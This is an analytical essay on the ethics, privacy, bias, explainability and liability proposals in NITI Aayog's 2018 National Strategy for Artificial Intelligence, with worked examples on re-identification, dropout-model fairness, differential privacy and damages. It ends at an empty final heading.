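# Ethics, privacy and security in NITI Aayog's 2018 National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence

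## The 2018 paper and the shortages of data, skills and computing it set out to remove

NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* is a discussion paper on how India should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, released it on 4 June 2018 under the slogan #AIforAll. Most of its roughly 115 pages cover the fields in which NITI Aayog expected AI to do the most social good (healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport) and the shortages of researchers, computing power and usable data that held India back in all of them. One chapter (pages 85–89) covers ethics, privacy and security. The plan for ending the data shortage is the part of the paper that puts the most strain on privacy.

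### Origin and status

NITI stands for National Institution for Transforming India. According to NITI Aayog's web page *Objectives and Features*, the Union Cabinet created the body by a resolution of 1 January 2015 to advise the central government and the states. It replaced the Planning Commission, according to PMINDIA, the prime minister's website. NITI Aayog has no power to make rules, so any safeguard in the 2018 paper would be binding only if a ministry, a regulator or Parliament adopted it.

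The strategy originated in India's budget speech of 1 February 2018, in which Finance Minister Arun Jaitley announced that NITI Aayog would start a national programme on AI, including research and the development of applications. His paragraph on AI did not mention ethics, privacy or safety. NITI Aayog added those subjects while drafting the strategy, which took about four months.

NITI Aayog credits four of its officials, Arnab Kumar, Punit Shukla, Aalekh Sharan and Tanay Mahindru, with writing the paper. It also thanks nVIDIA, Intel, IBM, McKinsey, Accenture and the software industry's trade body NASSCOM, and singles out Accenture for helping to produce the report. The list includes a few researchers, such as Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab, but no consumer or civil-rights organisations. Some of the firms had an interest in the outcome. nVIDIA makes the processors on which a national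 AI computer would probably run, and the box proposing such a computer is credited to nVIDIA. IBM was already working with NITI Aayog on crop forecasts. These interests are a reason to check where each figure comes from, though they don't make the analysis wrong.

The document's status was ambiguous from the start. Amitabh Kant, NITI Aayog's chief executive, called it an "essential pre-read" in his introduction, and a later chapter describes the recommendations as "descriptive rather than prescriptive by design", with wider consultation to follow. Yet *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, an entry by the Indian digital-rights group SFLC.in, records Kant's statement that a task force would carry out the suggestions quickly. A Government of India status report on that year's budget promises calls the document a "draft discussion paper" but says in the next sentence that NITI Aayog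 was implementing "this strategy". The OECD's *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in its policy database, simply lists it as India's national strategy.

The promised consultation had no obvious channel. *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, a detailed response by Abraham, Hickok and colleagues, was published that same June by the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), an Indian research organisation. It welcomed the document but criticised its quiet release and the lack of a call for public comments. A pre-read can reasonably leave out costs and timetables, but leaving out a problem is harder to excuse because a pre-read is meant to set out the problems.

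In 2017 the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right, but India had no general data protection statute governing what a hospital or phone company could do with the records it held. A committee led by B. N. Srikrishna, a retired judge, was still drafting one when the 2018 paper came out.

### Missing privacy rules as a barrier to adoption

In the executive summary, NITI Aayog lists five barriers to AI in India: scarce expertise; the absence of "enabling data ecosystems" (workable ways to get good data); high costs combined with low awareness; privacy and security, including the lack of formal rules on anonymisation (removing or altering details in data so that nobody can identify the people described); and too little collaboration. A second list, on page 46, has six challenges. It gives weak research its own entry, adds an unattractive intellectual property regime, omits collaboration,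 and changes the privacy item to "unclear privacy, security and ethical regulations".

Both lists include the missing rules, along with expensive computers and scarce engineers, among the things that slow adoption. The healthcare example likewise groups privacy concerns with two data problems: hospital chains do not share records, and open clinical data sets do not exist.

This view is coherent, since a hospital that does not know what the law allows will probably not share its data. But it sets a low bar, because a clear rule that permitted nearly everything would remove the obstacle just as well as a strict one. NITI Aayog aimed higher in places, describing privacy, security, ethics and intellectual property as "common denominators" of all its recommendations. Its recommendations on skills, computing and data can be checked against that description.

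### Skills and computing

India had many engineers but few AI researchers. It produced 2.6 million graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2016, second only to China. NITI Aayog reports that India had only 386 of the world's 22,000 PhD-educated AI researchers, or under 2%. That figure comes from the Global AI Talent Report 2018, which was based on LinkedIn profiles and so misses anyone without one. The same report found 44 presenters from India at leading AI conferences. NITI Aayog concedes that both counts have "inherent biases". From conversations with leading researchers, it also estimates that fewer than 50 people in the country were doing serious AI research, a figure it calls anecdotal.

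The figure for business is no more reliable. A survey by the chipmaker Intel and the market research company IDC found that only 22% of Indian firms used AI in any process, but the footnote breaks off where the survey's date should be. Publication counts are better evidence. Indian researchers published 331 AI papers in 2006 and 3,301 in 2016, and India ranked fifth in the world by number of papers for 2010–2016. It ranked nineteenth on the h-index, a measure that rewards papers other researchers cite. So the shortage seems to have been real, and to have been more a shortage of influential work than of output, though nobody could say with much confidence how many skilled people India lacked.

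NITI Aayog wanted National AI Fellowships to keep doctoral students in the country, and salaries at international levels to bring back academics of Indian origin. For existing workers it proposed tax breaks for employers who retrain staff, recognised certificates for private training institutes, and open online learning platforms. Colleges, which were short of qualified teachers, would let students take online courses for credit. NITI Aayog also hoped for mass employment in data labelling, which means tagging images or transcribing speech so that a model can learn from them. These jobs need little expertise, and India could compete for them on wages. Tax holidays might encourage firms to create them.

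The proposed training would prepare people to build AI systems or supply them with data. The skilling chapter has no programme for people who would audit or regulate these systems. Abraham and colleagues suggested that technical institutions should at least teach ethics and rights alongside AI.

NITI Aayog proposed two kinds of research institution. Centres of Research Excellence (COREs) would do basic research, starting at the leading institutes of science and technology, with indicative funding of INR 50–100 crore each (a crore is ten million, so about $7.5–15 million at the time). The suggested research areas included explainable AI, the study of how to give understandable reasons for a system's output. International Centres for Transformational AI (ICTAIs), led by industry, would turn research into products for the five chosen fields. Each would get seed funding of INR 200–500 crore,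 about $30–75 million, from government and companies together over its first five years. The strategy gives these ranges even though it says a few pages earlier that it avoids specific funding targets.

The first incentive NITI Aayog lists for companies is "access to high quality training data". NITI Aayog does not specify whose data this would be or on what terms companies would get it.

Both sets of centres would share a cloud computing platform called AIRAWAT, with a capacity of 100 "AI petaflops". A petaflop is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second. The prefix "AI" usually means the operations are low-precision, which is good enough for neural networks and gives a higher figure than the usual measure for supercomputers. NITI Aayog took Japan's ABCI machine as its model. It argued that the cost and scarcity of computing had led many Indian AI start-ups to incorporate abroad,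 and that one pooled machine would be cheaper than many small ones. It also said pooling would keep "national data secure", though the specification covers processing speed, storage and energy use in far more detail than who could see which data. NITI Aayog gave no price for AIRAWAT. Its diagnosis seems to have held up, since PIB, the government's press office, reported in October 2025 that the later IndiaAI Mission had 38,000 graphics processors.

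### The National AI Marketplace

NITI Aayog's most original remedy was for the shortage of data. It reasoned that making an AI product means collecting data, cleaning and labelling it, training a model on it, and fitting the model into a customer's systems. A large company can do all of this itself, but a start-up rarely can. Start-ups have trouble even collecting the data, because a few firms hold most of what is usable (NITI Aayog names Facebook and Google). Those firms also buy data in informal, one-off deals that newcomers lack the money and reach to negotiate. Without an open price, the sellers are probably underpaid.

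The National AI Marketplace would conduct this trade openly through three linked modules. In the first, owners would sell data. A diagnostic centre with an archive of scans, for instance, could sell them to companies that build disease-prediction models, without becoming an AI company itself. In the second, buyers would pay a crowd to label data. Anyone could tag objects in photographs, but students and professionals would label medical scans, and professionals would check the results. In the third, companies and public bodies that had posted problems they wanted solved could buy finished models or pay per use.

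NITI Aayog observes that nothing in the informal data trade ensures that data holders get people's consent before passing on their data. In its example of a formal market, the diagnostic centre would have to obtain consent from everyone it scanned, which "could create mechanisms through which individuals are ultimately compensated". That would improve on a hidden trade, but the wording is tentative, and NITI Aayog proposes no way for patients to withdraw consent later. The technology lawyer Asheeta Regidi (2018), in *Niti Aayog's Paper on AI is a good first step*, objected within days of the strategy's publication that the plan addressed the concerns of providers, owners and buyers far more than those of the people in the data. She asked whether sellers would anonymise the data, who would have access to it, how anyone would establish consent, and whether people could see or erase the data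 traded about them.

The platform's technical design does little to protect a patient's privacy. NITI Aayog considered a trusted central host but rejected it, mainly because few owners would keep such easily copied data on someone else's servers. It preferred a decentralised market built on blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers hold in common so that no single party can rewrite it. The budget speech had also promised to explore blockchain, which may have influenced the choice. A blockchain can show who bought a data set but cannot stop the buyer from copying the file and using it for something else, so the design serves an owner who wants payment better than a patient who wants privacy. The platform would also need traceability, access controls, a way to discover prices, and compliance with local and international regulations, though in June 2018 the main local regulation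 was still a committee's unfinished draft.

NITI Aayog left the hard choices to later rules. It thought the government ill-equipped to build such marketplaces and wanted private companies to run them, although it also allowed for an initial government effort to build the platform. The government's main job would be to issue "enabling regulations" covering standard permissions for the sale of personal data, standards for anonymisation and accurate labelling, and cybersecurity standards for the module that sells models. Oddly, the cybersecurity standards would cover only that module, although the other two would handle the scans. Abraham and colleagues welcomed this division of labour but thought the marketplace's legal and ethical framework needed much more discussion.

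An appendix adds three ways to share data outside the market. Ministries could open up their holdings, such as climate records, soil data and radio speech, after "proper privacy checks". Hospitals and banks could share anonymised personal data if the people concerned gave informed consent. The government might also require companies to share data "for social good"; the paper's example is individuals' travel patterns, which city planners could use to plan routes. This proposal involves the most compulsion, and it is the only one for which NITI Aayog mentions neither a privacy check nor consent.

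### How linked records identify people

On page 78, NITI Aayog explains that data differ from oil because datasets gain value when combined. Health and education records for the same million people are worth more together than apart because of the connections between them. Such connections are also how people come to be identified from data without names.

Suppose that a hospital group and an education board each strip out the names and give every person the same code in both files, so that a buyer can join them. Four rows of the joined file might look like this (the data are invented):

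| Code | Birth year | Sex | Postal area | Diagnosis (health file) | Education (education file) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A17 | 1990 | F | P | Asthma | Commerce degree, 2011 |
| B52 | 1990 | F | P | Depression | Civil engineering degree, 2012 |
| C08 | 1990 | F | P | Diabetes | Left school, 2006 |
| D31 | 1990 | F | P | Tuberculosis | Nursing diploma, 2011 |

Suppose an employer has an application from a woman born in 1990 who lives in postal area P. If the health file contains only these four women who match, a guess at her diagnosis has a one in four chance of being right. But her CV also mentions a civil engineering degree from 2012, and only B52 in the joined file matches all three details. The employer now knows about her depression, even though neither of the original files contained names.

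The problem remains in a larger file. Fifty birth years, two sexes and a hundred postal areas make 10,000 combinations, so a million people would average a hundred per combination. Adding twenty kinds of qualification and ten possible years of completion makes two million combinations, twice the number of people. Real populations are unevenly distributed, so many people would still share some combinations, but a great many others would be the only person with theirs.

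Less specific details make people harder to identify. If the education column read only "degree", two rows would fit the applicant instead of one, but the joined file would lose some of the detail that made it worth buying. An anonymisation standard therefore determines how much of the marketplace's most valuable product anyone may sell, so it is strange to leave the standard for later. Consent does not solve the problem either, because a patient who agrees to the sale of a scan can hardly foresee which other files a buyer will join to it.

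The strategy's executive summary mentions the risk of identifying individuals through data, and its ethics chapter acknowledges that this can happen even with an anonymised data set. However, the passage on linking data treats the connections only as a source of value.

Abraham and colleagues also objected that the proposals for sharing corporate and government data name no privacy techniques, such as anonymisation standards, pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) or differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much a result can depend on any one person's data). They are right about those proposals, but the criticism would be too harsh if applied to the whole document, because the marketplace chapter calls for anonymisation standards and the ethics chapter recommends research on differential privacy. NITI Aayog does not, however, provide a test that a data set must pass before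 its owner may share or sell it, or a body to apply one.

The most technical safeguard in the marketplace plan is multi-party computation, which NITI Aayog expected such a platform to support in the future. This method lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their records, so the hospital group and the education board could answer a researcher's question while each kept its own file. But the method hides only the inputs and doesn't limit what the answer reveals. If the employer may ask for the diagnosis of every woman born in 1990 who lives in area P and took a civil engineering degree in 2012, the computation will still return the diagnosis of depression.

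## What the paper says about bias, explainability and privacy

NITI Aayog begins the ethics chapter by observing that officials, regulators and judges already make biased decisions. It suggests that handing some of those decisions to algorithms, which can weigh more factors than a person can, might reduce discrimination and even protect privacy better. It still says that AI tools should meet "much higher standards for privacy and protection". Both positions are reasonable, but testing either one requires a measure, which the chapter does not provide. For example, nobody can tell whether a model is less biased than a school official without counting the errors of each.

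### Bias

NITI Aayog rejects the view, which it says many developers hold, that algorithms are neutral because a large and varied data set describes the world accurately. Existing data, it writes, may contain biases that have grown stronger over time. For example, if loan officers used to refuse most applicants from one neighbourhood, their records contain few people from there who repaid a loan. A model trained on those records gives the neighbourhood's residents low scores, the bank refuses them again, and the next model is trained on even fewer repaid loans.

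NITI Aayog proposes to identify the biases in each use of AI, assess their impact and find ways to reduce them. It calls this approach "reactive" and sees it as a stopgap until researchers can make data neutral, or build systems that stay neutral when the data are not. The approach is sensible, since bias in a crop forecast has little in common with bias in a loan decision. But NITI Aayog does not require anyone to follow it, or specify who should look for bias, whether they should look before or after a system goes into use, or how much bias would be too much. In a table of government actions on page 93, it proposes that ethics councils at the new research centres set standard practices, but these would not cover a state education department that buys a model from a company. The chapter also does not name any Indian group at risk, such as a caste or a religious minority.

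Abraham and colleagues found no satisfactory solutions in the chapter and no discussion of biased historical data in India. They listed tools that a government could have considered: certification by developers or an industry body, discrimination impact assessments, and investigations by a privacy regulator. They are right about these omissions. They also criticise the idea that systems correct themselves as they train on more data, but that objection hardly applies to NITI Aayog, which had also rejected faith in large data sets. Their most important point is that fairness has several definitions, and building one into a system often means choosing it over another.

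The paper's best defence is that researchers still disagreed about those definitions in 2018, so a short discussion paper had good reason not to choose one for every field. It should still have included a worked example, because the strategy describes a suitable case about fifty pages earlier.

### The school dropout model in Andhra Pradesh

The state government of Andhra Pradesh used Microsoft's machine-learning software to predict which students would leave school. According to NITI Aayog, the model processed data on all students, including their gender, socio-economic background and academic performance, along with their schools' infrastructure and their teachers' skills. It flagged about 19,500 probable dropouts from government schools in one district, Visakhapatnam, for the 2018–19 school year. Officials could then offer counselling to these students and their parents. NITI Aayog also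 suggests that test results could be used to advise students to enrol in vocational studies. The paper gives no error rate for the model, either overall or for any group of students.

The Wire's 2016 news report *Aadhaar in Andhra* had already published one performance figure. In it, Anil Bhansali of Microsoft India put the system's prediction rate at over 90%, after a pilot with 50,000 students in the tenth standard (aged about 15). The figure could still change once the company compared its predictions with the students who actually left. The Wire does not explain what the rate measures. If it is the share of students whom the model classified correctly, it is less impressive than it sounds, because where one student in ten drops out, a model that predicts no dropouts is right 90% of the time.

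An overall figure can also hide a difference between groups, as in this invented example:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Students who drop out | 100 | 100 |
| Dropouts flagged | 80 | 30 |
| Dropouts missed | 20 | 70 |
| Other students wrongly flagged | 80 | 30 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of dropouts missed | 20% | 70% |

The model is right about 900 students in each group, and a flag is equally reliable in both, since half of the flagged students drop out. But the model misses 20% of the dropouts in group A and 70% of those in group B. If flagged students get counselling, group B is worse off, because most of its dropouts get no help. If they are pressured to switch to vocational courses, group A is worse off, because 80 of its students are wrongly flagged, against 30 in group B. So officials have to decide what a flag is for before they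 can choose a measure of fairness. They could catch more of group B's dropouts by flagging its students at a lower risk score, but they would also wrongly flag more students who would have stayed, and they would first have to know who belongs to group B.

In 2018 it was realistic to worry that the model would make more errors for some groups than others. GISWatch's *Artificial intelligence in education in India* (2019), a case study of the project, cites a 2014 analysis of national survey data that found higher dropout rates among children from Muslim families, Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (the last two are historically marginalised groups recognised in the constitution). GISWatch also identified a weakness in the pilot's data. Dropout rates are highest in the ninth and tenth standards, just after free midday meals stop. Students who reach the tenth-standard examinations have already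 got through much of that period, so a model trained on their data might well miss children who leave earlier. The project disclosed too little for GISWatch to establish how much caste, gender or religion influenced the predictions. GISWatch also noted that NITI Aayog planned to extend the project with Microsoft, which makes the missing error rates harder to justify.

### Fairness tests from elsewhere

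There are reasons to doubt that a state could check such a model with tests borrowed from American research. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who worked with marginalised Indian communities, and reviewed AI systems in use in the country. Standard tests assume that each record describes one person accurately. The interviewees explained that in India, male heads of household often answer surveys on behalf of women, and women often borrow phones. Half the population had no internet access and so left little online data. Deleting a sensitive column doesn't solve the problem either, because a surname, occupation or language can reveal caste or religion.

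The goal of fairness may also differ in India. One popular test, equal opportunity, would require the dropout model to identify the same share of dropouts in both groups. Sambasivan and colleagues trace such tests to American legal ideas, whereas India's constitution provides for reservations, which are quotas for disadvantaged groups. Nearly all their interviewees brought up these quotas as a technique for algorithmic fairness. In Andhra Pradesh, that might mean setting aside some counselling places for particular groups regardless of the model's scores.

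They also describe a case in which developers identified a bias and tried to reduce it, as NITI Aayog recommends. The developers of a face recognition service used by police in eight states adapted a Western model to India by retraining it on photographs of film stars, who are overwhelmingly fair-skinned.

Sambasivan and colleagues name the Indian strategy among several that endorse fairness but pay less attention to what is fair locally, and the ethics chapter supports their criticism. Their interviews with experts cannot establish how often Indian systems fail, and NITI Aayog could not have cited work from 2021, but caste, reservations and shared phones were already known about when it wrote the strategy.

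### Explainability

A machine-learning model may contain millions of numbers adjusted automatically during training, and inspecting them usually doesn't reveal why the model produced a particular result. This is the "black box" problem. NITI Aayog attributes it to developers focusing on improving a narrow set of performance measures and paying less attention to how the algorithm succeeds. It expects demands for explanation to grow as AI is used for decisions with serious consequences for many people.

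The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence calls for understandable explanations instead of published code, on the ground that few clients of AI companies are experts. A head teacher would surely find an explanation such as "absences rose and maths marks fell" more useful than thousands of lines of software. But the argument covers only clients, and an auditor or a court's expert witness could make good use of the code.

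NITI Aayog also worries that people who learn what a system looks for will change their behaviour to game it. If a school knew that recorded absences led to flags, staff could mark absent children as present. The danger depends on the input, though. A child who attends more often to avoid a flag has done what the scheme was meant to achieve. NITI Aayog does not make this distinction and concludes that the subject needs more collaborative research. It does not require anyone to explain a decision.

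As an example of such research, a box describes the Explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA wanted techniques that would make models more explainable while keeping their performance high, and that would help users understand and appropriately trust them. NITI Aayog credits the programme with "substantial progress". This praise was premature, because the timetable in the same box has researchers demonstrating their first systems in May 2018 and finishing the first full evaluations in November, five months after the strategy came out.

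Abraham and colleagues argued that, beyond receiving explanations, the public should be able to audit AI that the government uses, particularly where it affects fundamental rights, and that source code should be available in some circumstances. They raised the case of an AI system that plays a part in a crime or a human rights violation. They also wanted more discussion of the trade-off between a complex, accurate model and a simpler one that people can understand, a trade-off NITI Aayog mentions only when quoting DARPA's aims.

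The case for audits is stronger than the case for disclosing source code. Someone who read every line of the dropout software would probably not discover the gap between groups A and B, because such a gap can come from the data and the learned numbers. An auditor could find it without seeing any code, by comparing the students who were flagged with the students who left in each group. Explanations would not reveal the gap, because each flagged student would get a plausible reason and nobody would ask about the students the model missed.

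In *AI in India*, a policy agenda published later in 2018 by the same organisation, Sinha, Hickok and Basu accepted that an explanation need not involve complete transparency. They thought a developer should be able to identify which inputs mattered most and which factors changed the outcome, without tracing every step inside the model. They combined this with audits during pilots and regularly afterwards, and with levels of disclosure that depend on the possible harm. This keeps what is sound in NITI Aayog's preference and adds a way to check the results.

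### Privacy

The privacy passage lists many concerns, including collection without consent, profiling and discrimination, but then narrows the debate to two complaints about companies. The first is that firms gain insights from consumers' data that the consumers cannot see or profit from. NITI Aayog suggests that firms explain how they use the data and what they offer in return. The second is that large data holdings give firms an unfair advantage, though NITI Aayog thinks this does not necessarily hurt consumers. Abraham and colleagues point out that the second complaint is not directly about privacy.

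Neither complaint covers data that a government collects, as Andhra Pradesh did. The Wire reported that the dropout model combined school records, examination results and socio-economic information from Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. According to a Microsoft newsletter, it used close to 100 variables. Bhansali said that the project used no personally identifiable information unless the client asked for it, and that the state government owned the data. But the finished system gave education officers a list of students with each one's probability of dropping out, so the client evidently needed to identify them.

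NITI Aayog makes seven recommendations on privacy. The most important is a data protection law based on the Srikrishna Committee's seven principles. The law should suit any technology (technology agnosticism) and cover government as well as companies (holistic application). People should give informed consent, and organisations should collect no more data than they need (data minimisation). Whoever controls the data should be accountable for its use. The law should also have a proper system of enforcement and penalties large enough to deter violations.

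Abraham and colleagues thought these principles generic, which is true of four of them, since they could apply equally to a law on food safety. The other three, consent, minimisation and controller accountability, are specifically about data. A greater weakness is that NITI Aayog adopted the committee's headings without its harder questions. In its *White Paper on Data Protection* of November 2017, the committee had already asked whether the law could guarantee access to the logic behind automated decisions. It gave the example of an airline pilot whom the authorities detained 80 times because an algorithm confused him with an IRA leader. It also considered separate rules for schools and governments that hold children's data, and a ban on potentially harmful profiling of children. NITI Aayog's ethics chapter does not discuss children's data, although the strategy presents a model for scoring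 schoolchildren as a success.

The strategy also recommends privacy rules for individual sectors, citing Japan's framework for robots and Germany's for self-driving cars. The table on page 93 lists manufacturing, financial services, identity, telecommunications and robotics, "etc.", as suggested sectors. The list names none of the five fields the strategy chose for AI. Abraham and colleagues sensibly advised reviewing existing sector rules first, because amending a rule often takes less time than writing a new one.

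A third recommendation is to compare Indian law with international standards such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. NITI Aayog mentions that French law gives people a right to an explanation when an algorithm contributes to an administrative decision. It praises this right but does not propose it for India. Abraham and colleagues complained that the strategy does not engage with rights to an explanation and to opt out of automated processing, and that it does not discuss data minimisation. The strategy mentions explanation and minimisation in a phrase each but develops neither, so the criticism stands. Minimisation conflicts with a model that uses nearly 100 variables, and with the linking of data sets in the National AI Marketplace.

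Copying the European rule on automated decisions would not have been enough. The *White Paper on Data Protection* warns that the GDPR's protection applies only to wholly automated decisions, so any human involvement might make it inapplicable. The protection could be lost, for example, if an education officer reads the list of likely dropouts and decides whom to visit.

Two more recommendations rely on voluntary action. The paper says developers should follow the privacy standards of the IEEE, an international engineers' association, and companies can use privacy impact assessments to regulate themselves. Abraham and colleagues objected that India lacked robust industry bodies. They preferred a system in which industry writes binding standards and a privacy commissioner approves and enforces them. Their criticism that the paper relies too much on self-regulation is a little harsh, since NITI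 Aayog also wanted a law, but until Parliament passed one, much would depend on companies' own efforts.

NITI Aayog also wants a national awareness campaign in several languages and lessons on privacy rights in schools and colleges. It recognises that people often consent without knowing what they are agreeing to, which is a problem with phone apps. Awareness helps less when the state collects the data because, as the Srikrishna Committee observed in the *White Paper on Data Protection*, people often have no choice but to give the government their data.

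None of these measures would help someone after a privacy violation. Abraham and colleagues called the strategy completely silent on redress, which is accurate for the privacy passage, because a penalty punishes the offender without compensating the victim. The committee, by contrast, had suggested that a data protection authority could order compensation. EPIC (2018), an American privacy group, supported the seven principles but also recommended a right for individuals to sue and a duty to report data breaches. India's Information Technology Act already allowed compensation for negligent security, but only from companies, so it would not have helped a student whose records a state education department had leaked.

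### Differential privacy

The remaining recommendation is to invest in research on methods that protect privacy while organisations share data. NITI Aayog gives one of them, differential privacy, its own box and credits the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork with developing it in 2006. The box has no formula, but the standard definition is short. Take two data sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a particular person's record and the other does not. A randomised analysis M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

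$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, adding a student's record can multiply the chance of any result by at most e^ε, or about 1.105, so a 10% chance can rise to about 11% at most. Anyone who sees the result therefore learns very little about her.

Analysts usually achieve this by adding random noise. For a simple count at ε = 0.1, the most common method raises or lowers the answer by about 10 on average. That hardly matters for a district total of 19,500 dropouts, but it makes a count of six in one class useless. The employer who tried to learn a job applicant's diagnosis from linked records would also fail, because the noise would hide a true count of one.

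The box on differential privacy correctly explains that the guarantee holds whatever other data sets exist, which simple anonymisation cannot offer, and that researchers can still learn about a population. It omits ε, the parameter that sets how strong the protection is, and doesn't mention that stronger protection makes results less accurate. Protection also weakens as more analyses are run. Ten analyses at ε = 0.1 can add up to ε = 1, at which point an outcome that had a 10% chance without a person's data could have a 27% chance with it, so somebody has to set a limit on the total. The box quotes a promise that a person "will not be affected, adversely or otherwise" by allowing the use of her data, which is too strong for any useful value of ε.

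NITI Aayog also introduces the method as a way to give people personalised services without identifying them. It would do little to achieve this in Andhra Pradesh. Engineers could train the dropout model so that no single student's record had much influence on it, but an officer would still have to enter a girl's record to get a prediction about her, and the method's guarantee does not cover that step.

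## What the paper says about security, liability and surveillance

The last passage of the ethics chapter is headed "Security in AI", but it is mostly about who should pay when an AI system causes harm. The chapter's introduction likewise links security to "the consequent accountability of any AI system". The paper's few remarks on protection against attackers appear in other chapters.

### Protection against attack

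On page 40, NITI Aayog warns that connected devices let hackers affect infrastructure across a whole city. Pune's new remotely controlled street lights, described on page 39, could be one such target. NITI Aayog suggests using more AI to find and fix weaknesses in online systems. It does not propose a security standard that a city would have to meet before connecting its lights or water meters. The strategy otherwise covers security only by planning cybersecurity standards for models on the National AI Marketplace and by listing security and cryptography among possible research topics for the COREs.

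Machine-learning systems also have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. An attacker can manipulate an input, for example by changing a few pixels in a scan so that a model misses a tumour a radiologist would still see. Someone with access to the training data can poison it with false labels. A paying customer can effectively steal a model by sending it thousands of queries and training a copy on the answers. Researchers had demonstrated all of these attacks before 2018, but the strategy does not discuss any of them.

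The omission matters for claims the strategy makes elsewhere. In a box on driverless cars, NITI Aayog reports that error rates in classifying objects had fallen from 28.5% to 2.5% since 2010, and concludes that the techniques are "mature enough to be used in Indian conditions". An average error rate on a standard set of photographs is weak evidence of how well a car would recognise objects on a crowded Indian road, and it doesn't measure whether somebody could fool the car by altering a road sign.

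The strategy's advice on careless annotators, the people who label data, is the closest it comes to addressing poisoned data. Several people would label the same item, professionals would check samples, and the platform would trace those who do poor work. These measures would weaken a poisoning attack but not stop it. If an attacker controls 10% of a large crowd, and the platform picks three annotators at random for each image and accepts the majority label, the chance that the attacker controls at least two of the three is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. With a single annotator the chance would be 10%, but even 2.8% allows 28,000 false labels in a set of a million images.

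### Who pays for harm

NITI Aayog offers four liability proposals as "one possible framework". Courts would apply a negligence test to damage caused by AI software, so a developer would pay only if it had been careless. Safe harbours would remove or limit liability for companies that took appropriate steps to design, test, monitor and improve their products. If several parties were at fault, each would pay only its own share of the damages. A lawsuit would require actual harm, not speculative damage or the fear of future damage.

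The alternative to the negligence test is strict liability, under which a maker pays even if it was careful. But in American product law, a seller is strictly liable only if the product was defective in its design, its manufacture or the information that came with it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025).

The main argument for a lighter rule is that liability can discourage useful inventions. *Torts of the Future* (Silverman, Goldberg and Wilsont, 2017), a report for the legal reform arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, made this argument about driverless cars. Injured people can sue over the crashes the cars cause, but the manufacturer earns nothing from the crashes they prevent, so heavy damages might keep a life-saving product off the road. A negligence rule also encourages testing, because a company can use good test records in its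 defence. NITI Aayog wants companies to produce such records by assessing possible damage at every stage of a model's development.

A patient would have to prove that a developer was careless, which is difficult because the developer holds the records and, as NITI Aayog concedes in the ethics chapter, hardly anyone understands what happens inside the model. NITI Aayog does not propose a right to see the records. In *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, Soyer and Tettenborn suggest strict liability for injury and death, and a special fault-based regime for harm to dignity or reputation. Some such division seems better than a single test for everything from a crop forecast to a cancer scan, though it would cost medical developers more.

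NITI Aayog prefers proportionate liability to joint and several liability for sharing damages. In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI model to read scans, the model misses a tumour, and the doctor fails to check. A court puts the patient's loss at INR 50 lakh (five million rupees) and finds the developer 60% at fault and the hospital 40%. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole sum from either party, and whichever pays can then claim the other's share. Under proportionate liability, the patient must collect INR 30 lakh from the developer and INR 20 lakh from the hospital.

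| What the patient recovers | Both can pay | Developer insolvent | Hospital insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | INR 50 lakh | INR 50 lakh | INR 50 lakh |
| Proportionate liability | INR 50 lakh | INR 20 lakh | INR 30 lakh |

The choice between joint and proportionate liability matters only when somebody cannot pay. If the developer is insolvent, joint liability makes the hospital cover INR 30 lakh for the developer's mistake, while proportionate liability leaves the patient with that loss. A hospital that might have to cover a supplier's share will avoid small suppliers, which would hurt the start-ups that the strategy is most intended to help. But start-ups are also the most likely to go bankrupt, and a hospital can choose its suppliers and ask whether they have insurance, which a patient cannot. Compulsory insurance for developers would protect both the hospital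 and the patient, but the passage does not mention it.

NITI Aayog thinks proportionate liability is especially suitable where someone used the AI in an unexpected or prohibited way. That is fair to a developer whose customer ignores instructions and uses a model meant for adults on children. But a developer that was not at fault would owe nothing under joint liability either.

### Safe harbours and testing standards

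A developer that has taken reasonable care is not liable under a negligence test, even without a safe harbour. A safe harbour adds certainty, because the company knows beforehand which steps will count. It can also protect a careless company if the required steps fall short of reasonable care. Suppose the developer in the example had run every required test but ignored another hospital's warnings about missed tumours. A court might well call that negligent. If the safe harbour still applied, the patient would get only the hospital's INR 20 lakh, even though the developer could also pay.

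Much therefore depends on what the "appropriate steps" are, and the strategy does not list them. Abraham and colleagues objected that it fails to treat some uses, such as healthcare and autonomous transport, as more critical than others. In those fields, they argued, testing and quality standards had to come before any discussion of safe harbours. That order is safer because a legislature that grants the protection first has little left to bargain with, although the promise of a safe harbour could give industry a reason to help write the standards. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on a Californian policy report, also calls safe harbours for AI companies "a risky strategy", because nobody is sure how large the risks are or how well the precautions work.

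Abraham and colleagues also noted that the strategy offers no immunity or incentive to researchers and whistleblowers who report privacy breaches and security weaknesses. A safe harbour could cover them too. *Liability rules and standards*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, mentions independent researchers alongside AI companies as possible beneficiaries of one. In the scan example, a researcher free to test the model might have found the fault before the patient's visit.

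The actual-harm requirement has a respectable purpose, since a company might otherwise have to pay for harm that never happens. Silverman and colleagues defend the traditional rule that a plaintiff must show an injury, and describe lawsuits against carmakers, toymakers and a medical device manufacturer over claims that someone could hack their products or use them to spy on customers. But NITI Aayog would block the lawsuit itself, with no exception for people who want a court order instead of money. Patients who learned that a model was missing tumours might be unable to sue until it missed one of theirs.

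### The air-accident analogy

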